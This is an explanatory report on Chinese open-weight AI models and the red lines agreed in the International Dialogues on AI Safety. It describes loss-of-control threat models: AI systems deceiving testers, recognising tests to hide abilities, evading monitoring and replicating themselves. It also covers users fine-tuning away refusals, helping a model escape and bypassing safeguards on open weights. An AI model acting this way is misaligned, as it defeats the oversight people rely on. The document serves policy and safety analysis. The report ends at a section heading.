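# Chinese Open-Weight AI Models and Chinese Scientists' Red Lines on Loss of Control

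## What open weights, loss of control and red lines mean

Since 2023 senior Chinese scientists have met Western colleagues at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and signed statements asking for "red lines", which are things no AI system may do, such as copying itself without human approval or escaping human control. At a dialogue held alongside the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, leading Chinese and foreign scientists signed a statement that Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference calls the Shanghai Consensus. Over the same years Chinese companies became the main source of powerful AI models that anyone can download, and neither the companies nor the Chinese government can recall a model once its files are released.

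These two facts conflict in places, but part of the apparent conflict comes from vocabulary. "Open source", "loss of control", "red line" and "safety" each have more than one meaning, and for some of them the range of meanings differs between English and Chinese.

### What a developer gives away with the weights

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or DeepSeek consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights. They determine how strongly each part of a neural network affects the next, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the network's answers become useful. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying its weights costs almost nothing. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, study it, or train it further for another purpose, which is called fine-tuning.

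*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) surveys the evidence on AI safety, with advisers from over 30 countries and international bodies, including China. It places the ways of sharing a model on a scale. At one end, the developer lets no outsider use the model. Next come several forms of hosted access, in which people use the model through an app, a website or a programming interface (API) while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model without giving them the weights. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for download, as DeepSeek did with R1 in January 2025. At the other end, a fully open developer also publishes the training data and code, and puts no restrictions on their use.

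Most models that people call "open source" are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the weights but keeps the training data and training code private. Experts still disagree about which parts a developer must publish for a model to count as open source. The difference matters to a researcher who wants to repeat the training or see what the model learned from. It matters much less for recalling a released model, since anyone who has the weights can keep running it indefinitely. Chinese officials generally say "open source" when they mean open weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, traces their stock phrase "open source and openness" to a 2017 national AI plan that predates large language models, so the phrase also has an older and wider sense of sharing technology.

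Websites that host models can delete a model's page, which stops many casual users but doesn't remove copies on private disks or other sites. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) reports over one billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models and more than 200,000 derivative models built on them. Not everyone can run every model at full capacity, since the most capable ones can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware, as Webster points out. But a user without such hardware can still download a smaller model.

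### Which safeguards stay behind

When a developer hosts its model, users can reach it only through the developer, and most of the developer's protections depend on this. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reviews an existing set of Chinese safety protocols to see which would still work after an open release. Tse, Galeev and colleagues work at Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and at the model developer Z.ai. For medium-risk models, the older protocols relied on user identity checks, filters on API inputs and outputs, and oversight of where customers deploy the model. None of these work once the user has the model weights. The table shows what happens to the main protections.

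| Protection | Hosted access | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks, usage limits, account bans | The developer applies them | Gone |
| Filters on prompts and answers | Run on the developer's servers | Any filter that comes with the weights is optional for the user |
| Monitoring for abuse | The developer can watch the traffic | The developer sees nothing |
| Repairs and withdrawal | One update reaches every user | Each user decides whether to update; old copies remain |
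| Training the model to refuse harmful requests | Part of the weights | Travels with the weights, but further training can remove it |
| Leaving dangerous material out of the training data | Part of the weights | Travels with the weights and is harder to undo |

The term "provider-side safeguards" covers the protections in the first four rows. Hosting alone does not make a model safe, and Tse and colleagues concede that customers have used hosted fine-tuning services to override a closed model's protections. The developer of a hosted model can at least notice this and close the customer's account.

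### Loss of control is a different danger from misuse

Loss of control occurs when people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which one or more systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. They argue that a system would need the capabilities to undermine control, a tendency to use them that way, and a setting that allows it to. The capabilities they list include deceiving people, recognizing tests, evading monitoring, and autonomous replication, in which a system makes working copies of itself without human approval or help. They distinguish this from a slower, "passive" loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions to AI that they lose control without any system seizing it. Experts disagree widely on how likely loss of control is. Some consider human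 extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring would catch the problem in time.

Misuse is when a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, for instance to write malicious software. The system still does what its user wants, whereas in a loss of control it does something that nobody in charge wants.

By this standard, releasing weights that nobody can take back is not a loss of control. The developer no longer decides who runs the model or how, but each person who runs a copy can still switch that copy off. Tse and colleagues rely heavily on this distinction. Their framework covers misuse and accidents but deliberately excludes loss of control, because they say there is "no substantial evidence" that open release makes it worse than closed release does. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. One of the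 two organisations behind that judgement publishes open weights as its business, and so far there is little evidence either way, so the omission reflects the state of research more than an absence of danger.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a joint research agenda by Chinese and international scientists, also keeps the two apart, however. It treats open weights mainly as a problem of misuse that crosses borders. It places loss of control in a separate chapter of concerns, next to developers' growing use of AI to automate their own research and oversight. On that view, the danger of losing control arises inside the laboratory, before a model is released.

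The two dangers still overlap, and any conflict between the firms' releases and the scientists' red lines would arise from that overlap. Bengio and colleagues note that a person could deliberately design or instruct a system to escape human control, out of malice or a belief that AI should be free. Someone with downloaded weights could try this without a provider watching, and could first train away the model's tendency to refuse. Developers who build on a published model also inherit its flaws, including any ability to evade monitoring.

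### Red lines and thresholds

A red line is an agreed prohibition on any AI system having a particular capability or showing a particular behaviour. When a model passes a risk threshold, the developer must take a specific step, usually adding protection, and may then continue. Companies tend to write their thresholds as if-then commitments. In 2025, for example, several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, and released the models with additional safeguards.

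Chinese safety researchers often use colours to combine the two. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) proposed a "yellow line" as an early warning. A model below it needs only basic testing, but once a model crosses it, the developer has to apply stricter checks before the model gets near a red line. Tse and colleagues use both colours and define red lines as unacceptable outcomes in areas that include cyberattack, biological threats, mass manipulation and loss of control. They also advise developers of open-weight models to treat a capability as dangerous sooner than they would in a hosted model, because open-weight models have no second layer of protection.

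"Red line" means different things in these documents. Under the framework, a developer whose open-weight model crosses a red line suspends or postpones its release until a new evaluation. The scientists' statements concern whether such a system may exist at all, even on a private server. A company could therefore follow the framework by withholding a model and still cross the scientists' red line by building it.

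Both uses need a testable line, and the Singapore agenda still lists "clear, operationalizable red lines" on loss of control as work for researchers. Almost everyone can agree that AI should not replicate beyond human control, but it is much harder to agree on which test result would count as crossing that line, and how much human help the AI could have had in reaching it.

### Anquan and shikong

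Mandarin generally has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". Bengio and colleagues call a system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, and secure if it withstands interference such as cyberattacks or leaks. Readers of a Chinese text have to work out which is meant, and official translators switch between the two. In *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, which covers Xi's address to the World AI Conference in July 2026, Sheehan (2026) finds no very consistent logic in the translators' choices.

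This matters beyond translation because *anquan* also covers the security of the state and its control of information. Sheehan notes that China's first technical document on emergency response for generative AI dealt mainly with "content risks" and only partly with data, cybersecurity and tampering with models. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) goes further and argues that key parts of the official idea of AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. Readers should check whether a Chinese "AI safety" rule concerns runaway systems, hackers or forbidden speech before counting it as support for the scientists' red lines.

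*Shikong* (失控), "loss of control", is similarly ambiguous. It can mean an AI system escaping human direction, which is what the scientists worry about, but it can also mean the state losing control of a technology, or a factory machine malfunctioning. The meaning of its opposite, *kekong* (可控, "controllable"), has changed over time. According to Sheehan, in the 2010s it meant a vague idea of national control over AI technology, and the explicit worry about humanity losing control came in only in the early 2020s. Officials now express that worry in a fixed and fairly unambiguous formula, that AI must always remain under human control, which Sheehan traces to a set of ethical norms from 2021.

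Xi used the formula in his speech and then, near the end, called for better measures against *shikong*. Reuters reporters Chen, Hall and Baptista took him to be warning of autonomous systems that evade human oversight. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* on the conference, also thinks misbehaving AI is the most likely meaning. She is less sure that China's leaders share the international safety community's fears, and could not tell whether talk of restricting foreign access to Chinese models reflected those fears or a wish to stop know-how leaking abroad. The ambiguity matters because a rule against *shikong* in the sense of leakage could keep weights inside China without changing how the models behave.

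### The people and institutions

Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University is the most prominent of the scientists who signed, and China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Two other signatories, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin, also work at Tsinghua. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes Xue as an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet.

DeepSeek is the Hangzhou start-up whose R1 model drew the world's attention to Chinese open weights. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, publishes the Qwen models. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, grew out of research at Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. MiniMax is a Shanghai start-up that publishes its own models. ByteDance, which created TikTok, runs the Doubao chatbot.

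The Cyberspace Administration of China leads on AI content rules and standards. The National Development and Reform Commission plans industrial policy. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) runs technology export controls, and new export control rules of October 2026 sort models into tiers.

Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed research institute that builds and tests models. Concordia AI, which calls itself an independent social enterprise, wrote a general risk framework with the laboratory and the open-weight framework with Z.ai. These groups overlap. Yao, Xue and Zhang served on the steering committee of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* with the laboratory's Zhou Bowen and Concordia's Brian Tse. Tse is also the first-named contributor to the framework with Z.ai.

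### Where the views part

Three questions divide these people and institutions, and the outside observers who study them.

How close the released models already come to the red lines depends partly on whether a tester examines the model as its developer shipped it or, as Tse and colleagues recommend, the most dangerous version that a well-equipped outsider could make from it. Some Chinese experts have told Webster that any extraordinary danger would probably appear first in American systems, which by a common estimate are about six months ahead. That would give Beijing time to react if the warning arrives before the next release.

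People disagree about whether a red line can be enforced once a model's weights are public. A ban on certain behaviour needs someone who can enforce it on every copy, and after an open release the developer can no longer do that centrally. Those who think enforcement is still possible rely on testing before release, on what developers leave out of the training data, and on the sites that distribute models. Sceptics answer that a single missed capability is enough to defeat these safeguards, because a release cannot be undone.

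The firms choose what to release, for both commercial and safety reasons. The scientists can sign statements and give advice, but they cannot veto a release. Webster has no doubt that the government could stop one if it wanted to, but he thinks it has not yet settled how to balance openness against control.

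## What the Chinese scientists signed

Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety in October 2023 with Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. The group has met five times, in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London, and participants signed a joint statement each time. The statements are recommendations to governments and AI developers and are not binding, even on the signatories. The first and latest statements explicitly address open models.

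### Oxford, October 2023

More than 20 scientists and governance experts met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, from 18 to 20 October 2023. Some of them signed the statement that IDAIS (2023) released at the end of the month. The signatories warned that users could easily bypass developers' safety filters and that future systems might escape human control.

The signatories asked governments to require registration for creating, selling or using any model above a certain capability threshold, "including open-source copies and derivatives". They also asked governments to monitor large data centres, track AI incidents and require independent audits of frontier developers. They said developers should share their risk assessments with the authorities and spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

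The Oxford group also wanted red lines but didn't yet specify them. It did say that if a system crosses one, that system and every copy of it should be shut down immediately, and that governments should build and preserve the capacity to do this. It also wanted developers of the most advanced models to satisfy regulators, during training and again before deployment, that their systems won't cross the lines.

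The Chinese text, which Tsinghua University published alongside the English, is a little firmer. Developers have to demonstrate safety "to regulators' satisfaction" in the English version, and to obtain the regulators' approval (*pizhun*, 批准) in the Chinese. The signatories believe that AI "may" pose an existential risk in the coming decades according to the English text, but the Chinese uses *jiang* (将), "will".

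Neither version calls on developers to stop publishing models. An open model can be registered like any other. The shutdown demand is much harder to reconcile with publication, because no developer or government can reach every copy stored on private disks.

### Beijing, March 2024

The second dialogue, on 10 and 11 March 2024, produced the list that people usually call the scientists' red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five red lines, and the signatories called the list non-exhaustive.

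| Red line | No AI system should ... | What the line restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance" | An ability |
| Power seeking | act to increase its power and influence unduly | An action |
| Assisting weapon development | substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons convention | Mainly an effect on what people can do |
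| Cyberattacks | be able to carry out, autonomously, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | An ability |
| Deception | be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its likelihood or capability of crossing the other lines | An ability |

Because the red line on replication uses the words "able to", a model that could copy itself to another server unaided has crossed it, even if the model has never tried and its developer has never let anyone else use it.

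The phrase "approval and assistance" sets two conditions that must both be met. If a user tells an AI agent to copy itself and the agent does all the work, it has approval but no assistance, so on a strict reading it has crossed the line. The signatories didn't say how much help counts as assistance. A person might type one command, hand over a server password, or rent the new server and install the software. Anyone who designs a test for self-replication has to decide which of these count as assistance, and that decision alone may determine whether a model passes.

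The word "improve" widens the red line considerably. The scientists specified that the line covers both exact copies and "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". An AI system that could design and train its own successor would cross the line unless it needed people both to agree and to take part. This affects research at any company that uses AI to help build AI, where human involvement can shrink gradually without anyone noticing when the AI is doing more than assisting.

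The signatories also did not specify whose approval counts. If anyone's approval is enough, a stranger who downloads a model and helps it spread has supplied both approval and assistance. The wording covers a system that can escape by itself, but much less clearly one that someone helps to escape.

To enforce the red lines, the Beijing group asked governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. It said registration should give governments "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". The Beijing text does not mention open weights, and its closest reference to them is the word "distribution". To stem the distribution of an open-weight model, a government would have to act before the weights were published.

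Countries would also gain access to global markets only if an international audit found that their rules met a common standard. Developers would have to use rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs to show convincingly that their systems won't cross the red lines.

On the second day the scientists took the proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the developer 01.AI. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account on the website of the safety research group FAR.AI, whose chief executive had signed the statement. Expressing enthusiasm at a meeting is not the same as adopting a policy.

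### Venice, September 2024

Six months later the participants met to discuss enforcement. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), also on FAR.AI's site, describes the meeting as an attempt to propose concrete ways to prevent breaches of the Beijing red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) has three main parts.

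One proposal is a set of emergency agreements between states. National safety authorities would commit to model registration, disclosure by developers, incident reporting, contingency plans and "tripwires" (preset warning points). An international body would bring these authorities together and make sure each state adopted a minimum set of measures.

The signatories also proposed that a model below an early-warning threshold should need only limited testing, much as in the Chinese "yellow line" proposal of the same year. Above the threshold, the developer would have to submit a safety case before deployment. A safety case is a quantitative analysis, like those used in other safety-critical fields, that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. The signatories asked for one because testing gives only a coarse picture of a model. States could also require independent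 experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or deployed it.

The Venice group suggested that duties continue after deployment, with continuous automated assessment of a model's behaviour, central incident databases, and reports on where critical systems use AI. It also proposed run-time checks to verify that the assumptions of the safety case still hold and to shut the model down safely if somebody operates it outside its intended setting.

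The last part is research on verification. The scientists wanted methods that would let a state check a developer's test results and whether the promised protections are in place, without exposing secrets. States might later use similar methods to check each other's claims, including declarations of large training runs. The options include independent audits, software that keeps an audit trail, and mechanisms built into AI chips.

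Open weights are absent from the Venice text as well. Most of its machinery assumes an identifiable developer with continuing influence over the model.

### Shanghai, July 2025

At the fourth dialogue, from 22 to 25 July 2025, the scientists wrote in the Shanghai Consensus that some current AI systems show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI pointed out that the earlier statements had treated such risks as largely in the future.

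IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* summarises the demands. Developers should have to provide assurance that their systems are safe through rigorous evaluations, red-teaming (deliberately trying to provoke dangerous behaviour) and monitoring before and after deployment. An account on the Chinese news portal NetEase adds that pre-deployment evaluations should include third-party assessments. Governments should agree on verifiable red lines and support an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Researchers should develop systems that are safe by design.

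Deception was the last of the five Beijing red lines, and in Shanghai it became the main subject. It undermines the other four because regulators and developers mostly rely on tests to find out whether a model has crossed them, and a model that recognises a test can pass it by hiding an ability. If the deception is discovered later, the developer can still withdraw a hosted model but cannot recall published weights.

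The red lines also shifted somewhat from abilities to behaviour. Three of the five Beijing lines restrict abilities, whereas IDAIS describes the Shanghai lines as actions that AI must never take, and Concordia AI calls them "behavioral". Behaviour is easier to observe, and a model can be capable of misbehaving without breaking a rule about behaviour. But a violation may be discovered only after it has happened. Neither IDAIS's summary nor Concordia AI's mentions open weights.

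### London, April 2026

The fifth dialogue met at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains the full statement in English and in an official Chinese translation. The statement is mainly about misuse, specifically attacks by people who use AI. The Oxford statement also named misuse before loss of control, but it discussed both. The London statement does not use the phrase "red line".

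The signatories put cyberattacks first because they thought these were the most immediate danger. They wrote that frontier systems could finish in hours coding work that would take expert teams weeks, and could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. They expected groups with minimal resources to gain some state-level attack capabilities within a year, and thought some damage was already likely. They saw the same pattern developing more slowly in biology.

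The signatories end by calling events in cyber a warning about biological risks and about "loss of control over increasingly autonomous AI systems". They reason that capabilities in cyber arrived before the defences did, and that the same could happen with autonomous systems. This is an argument by analogy, and the signatories give no evidence that a model with strong hacking skills will try to escape. There is also a technical connection, which they didn't spell out. A system that can break into other computers on its own can already do one of the harder steps in copying itself beyond its owners' reach.

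London is also where the dialogues finally dealt with open weights in detail. The signatories asked governments and developers to agree on thresholds of cyber capability. A model that reached one would face testing before deployment and, where warranted, a delayed release, under a legal compact and not only voluntary promises. Delays need not be permanent, they added, but are "particularly important for frontier open-weight releases, which are irreversible". The Chinese version describes the models as ones that nobody can recall once released. (The translation isn't always so close. "Trillions of dollars and millions of lives" at stake in English became hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in Chinese.)

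Developers should control access to the models with the most advanced cyberattack capabilities, for instance by verifying users' identities. They should also give trusted defenders early access so they can fix weaknesses before wider deployment. Governments should build their own capacity to test such models.

On biology, the scientists described existing safeguards inside models, particularly open-weight ones, as "fragile and routinely bypassed". They said only vetted users should have access to the most dangerous biological capabilities and datasets until wider defences mature. The London group also wanted tiered oversight, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Authorities would get early access to potentially dangerous systems so that developers don't make the important judgements alone.

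The signatories separately advised open-weight developers to remove high-risk biological knowledge from the training data. They called this one of the few protections that might work for an open release, but not a lasting solution by itself. The two pieces of advice are consistent if filtering works, because a model that never acquired the dangerous knowledge doesn't need to be restricted to vetted users. The statement doesn't propose a similar filter for cyberattack skills, and one would be difficult to design because those skills overlap so much with ordinary programming.

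### The signatories

Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin among the London signatories. The table covers the first four statements and signatories who work at Chinese institutions. Their posts come mainly from the list on the IDAIS site, and some may have held different posts when they signed.

| Signatory | Post | Statements |
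|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Dean at Tsinghua University and of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, former president of Baidu | Oxford, Beijing, Shanghai (lists differ on Venice) |
| Zeng Yi | Chinese Academy of Sciences; member of a UN advisory body on AI | Oxford, Beijing, Venice |
| Zhang Hongjiang | Founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Oxford, Beijing, Venice |
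| Xue Lan | Dean of Schwarzman College and head of the AI governance institute, Tsinghua | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai |
| Fu Ying | Former vice foreign minister | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai |
| Wang Zhongyuan | Director of BAAI | Beijing, Venice |
| Yang Yaodong | Peking University | Beijing, Venice |
| Huang Tiejun | Chairman of BAAI, professor at Peking University | Beijing |
| Zhang Peng | Founder and chief executive of Zhipu (Z.ai) | Beijing |
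| Li Hang | Head of research at ByteDance | Beijing |
| Edward Tian (Tian Suning) | Chairman of China Broadband Capital and AsiaInfo | Beijing |
| Tian Tian | Chief executive of the AI company RealAI | Beijing, Shanghai |
| Tang Jie | Chief scientist of Zhipu, professor at Tsinghua | Venice |
| Yang Chao | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Venice |
| Lu Chaochao | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Venice, Shanghai |
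| He Tianxing | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Tsinghua | Venice, Shanghai |
| Xu Wei | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Tsinghua | Shanghai |
| Zhu Yibo | Co-founder of the model developer StepFun | Shanghai |
| Wei Kai and Hu Naying | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | Shanghai |
| Fu Jie | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Shanghai |
| Gao Qiqi and Pan Xudong | Fudan University | Shanghai |
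| Brian Tse | Chief executive of Concordia AI | Shanghai |

Zhang Ya-Qin helped convene the Venice meeting, and FAR.AI's page on IDAIS lists him as a signatory, but he is not on the dialogues' own list. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, took part in the Shanghai dialogue, which his laboratory co-hosted, but his name is not among the signatories.

Zhipu's chief executive signed the red lines in Beijing, and its chief scientist signed in Venice. Zhipu also publishes the weights of its GLM models, so any conflict between the red lines and open release cannot be explained as university scientists asking for one thing while companies did another. Zhipu's leaders either saw no conflict between the two or accepted it.

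In Yicai Global's July 2025 interview, *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, Yao said that AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design, and that people might find it difficult to control AI that becomes smarter than they are. He also thought that people everywhere could live better with AI as long as safety governance worked well.

In London, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin endorsed delays and data filtering for open-weight models, but not a general ban. On 30 April 2026, Xue Lan joined American scholars at a public meeting on Capitol Hill chaired by Senator Bernie Sanders. According to Tsinghua University's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), the speakers warned of existential risks and called for stronger international cooperation.

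### Two wider appeals in 2025

In autumn 2025, the idea of red lines spread well beyond the dialogues. More than 300 prominent figures and 90 organisations backed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched that September during the UN General Assembly. It calls for international red lines against a wider set of dangers than the Beijing list covers, including large-scale manipulation, disinformation and mass unemployment.

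In October the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities in all areas, until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. The ban would apply to building such a system, whether or not anyone planned to publish its weights.

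### Whether a signatory can also publish weights

Four of the five Beijing red lines restrict what an AI system itself does or can do. The red line on replication forbids a system to copy itself. When a company uploads its weights and a million people download them, people are doing the copying, with their own approval and effort, which the red line doesn't forbid. So the chief executive of a company that publishes open weights could sign the Beijing statement and release a model the next day without contradicting himself, provided the model couldn't replicate unaided.

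A model that can replicate unaided crosses the red line whether or not its developer publishes it, and publication puts it on machines where nobody can enforce a shutdown. The burden of proof in the Beijing statement is therefore heavier for an open release. The developer has to be confident about both the model as trained and what others could turn it into with further training.

The argument also works less well for the red line on weapons, which concerns what people can do with a model's help. A model with considerable knowledge of dangerous pathogens may give almost no useful help to someone planning an attack when it runs on the developer's servers, behind filters and identity checks. The same weights may give a lot of help without the filters and after some training to remove refusals. Publishing the weights can therefore itself cause a model to cross this red line. Releasing weights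 is formally compatible with having signed the red line on replication, but whether it is compatible with the one on weapons depends on what the weights contain.

Some of the other duties in the statements fit open release better than others. A developer can easily register a model with the authorities before publishing it. Oxford's "derivatives" are harder to register because popular open models have so many of them. A capability threshold would exempt most, but somebody would have to measure their capabilities to know which. Registering the use of a model would depend on people who run it privately reporting that they do.

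Open weights make some kinds of verification easier because outside researchers can examine them without asking the developer for access or trusting its account of the results. But the Venice signatories also wanted to verify that the protections in a safety case were in place, and researchers can't confirm that for a copy someone else has modified by testing only the original model.

Monitoring after deployment is the measure least suited to open-weight models. The developer can't see what happens on private machines, and a user can delete a run-time check as easily as any other software. Incident databases and reports on critical systems would still be useful, since hospitals, power companies and other users can supply the information. Chip mechanisms might in principle apply to private copies, if states ever agreed to install them.

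Open release conflicts most clearly with the London statement. A developer can test and repair a model before releasing it openly, but can't verify the identity of everyone who runs it afterward. The signatories asked for this kind of access control on models with the most advanced cyberattack capabilities, so anyone who signed in London and then published such a model would be acting against the statement. The London text leaves developers free to publish less capable models.

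## Why Chinese firms release their weights

When Zhipu's chief executive signed the Beijing red lines in March 2024, the company still kept the weights of its flagship model private. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes Zhipu's product director, Li Zixuan, as saying that the company began releasing them after seeing what open release did for DeepSeek. Li describes a business decision, and most of the reasons Chinese firms give are also commercial.

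### From Llama to Kimi K3

In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of the most powerful chips for training AI, and a month later OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Chinese developers hurried to catch up, and many started from Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes how quickly that dependence ended. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost more market value in one day than any company had before in US history.

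DeepSeek also released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and resell the work. It had restricted redistribution and large-scale commercial use of its previous model, V3. Alibaba chose similarly loose terms for Qwen3. Baidu published the weights of Ernie 4.5 in June 2025, even though its chief executive had been one of China's loudest advocates of closed models. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the "DeepSeek Moment"* describes a growing agreement among leading Chinese companies that open release was a long-term strategy.

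Nobody can count every copy of an open model, so researchers count downloads and derivative models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, or measure traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests to many hosts. Hugging Face (2026) has published a newer download share than Meinhardt and colleagues had, and daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* gives the American share for the same period. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) has the latest totals.

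| Measure | Period | Chinese models | For comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Hugging Face downloads | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | US 15.8% | Meinhardt and colleagues |
| Share of Hugging Face downloads, later count | February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% | US 36.5% | Hugging Face, daily.dev |
| Share of new derivative models, by origin of the base model | September 2025 | 63% | All others 37% | Meinhardt and colleagues |
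| Share of use on OpenRouter | Late 2025 | Nearly 30% | 1.2% a year earlier | Kotasthane and colleagues |
| Weekly use on OpenRouter | 9 to 15 November 2026 | 119.1 trillion tokens (pieces of words) | In first place for 29 weeks | People's Daily |
| Total downloads | By November 2026 | Over 10 billion | | People's Daily |

The rise in the Chinese share of Hugging Face downloads from 17% to 41% is not a real jump, because the later count probably leaves out most models from individuals and groups with no clear home country. Those models account for about half of all downloads. In both counts, Chinese models have roughly a tenth more downloads than American ones.

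Download counts are also weak evidence of who runs the most powerful models. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that models with under one billion parameters (another word for weights) account for 83% of all downloads to date, and that no model from 2026 is among the 25 most downloaded. Alibaba's Qwen family benefits because it includes many small models. By August 2026 Alibaba had released more than 460 Qwen models, and other developers had built over 300,000 derivatives of them, according to Rai (2026). Rai also reports 3 billion downloads in six months, although other coverage gives the same number without a time frame.

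The largest Chinese releases came in the second half of 2026. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and uploaded its weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it the largest open-weight model in the world. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) says that the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis ranked it third overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both closed models. In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 and Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. DeepSeek's V4 series had reached V4.1 Flash by October.

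Moonshot then released an improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and published its weights in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. So on at least some tasks, people can download a model about as good as those American companies were selling only as a hosted service that autumn.

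American companies publish weights too, and *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) describes Western open models as recovering in October. But OpenAI and Google offer their most capable systems only as hosted services.

### The compute gap

Chinese founders say they are badly short of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result. Cheung and Wang cite a GitHub page for this, so it is second-hand. Tang Jie, the Zhipu co-founder who signed the Venice statement, said in January that the gap between Chinese and American models, in performance and computing power, may not have narrowed at all.

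Chinese firms also appear to spend far less on AI than American firms. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, cites estimates that four American companies invested at least $350 billion in AI in 2025, while China's main cloud providers invested less than $40 billion. A Bank of America estimate puts the Chinese figure at up to $98 billion. The paper also compares the largest training runs of 2025, in which xAI used about 33 times as much computation for Grok 4 as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max.

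Chinese models trail by much less than one would expect from these numbers. Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI says Chinese companies spend less than a tenth as much on training as the top American companies and are six to nine months behind. Kotasthane and colleagues attribute the savings partly to efficient designs that use only a fraction of a model's parameters for each query. Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, also saves money. In July the White House's head of science policy accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale to build K3. A company that spends less on training has less money to recover by keeping its models closed.

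Cheung and Wang see open release as a way to make up for missing hardware, because developers around the world improve the models for free. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, was more doubtful, saying in August 2025 that publishing weights doesn't help improve the base model. Lee describes a kind of study group in which Chinese labs learn from each other's releases. That can help the whole industry catch up, but a company can learn from its rivals' weights without publishing its own, so explaining why a particular company publishes requires looking at what it gets in return.

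### Fame, customers and trust

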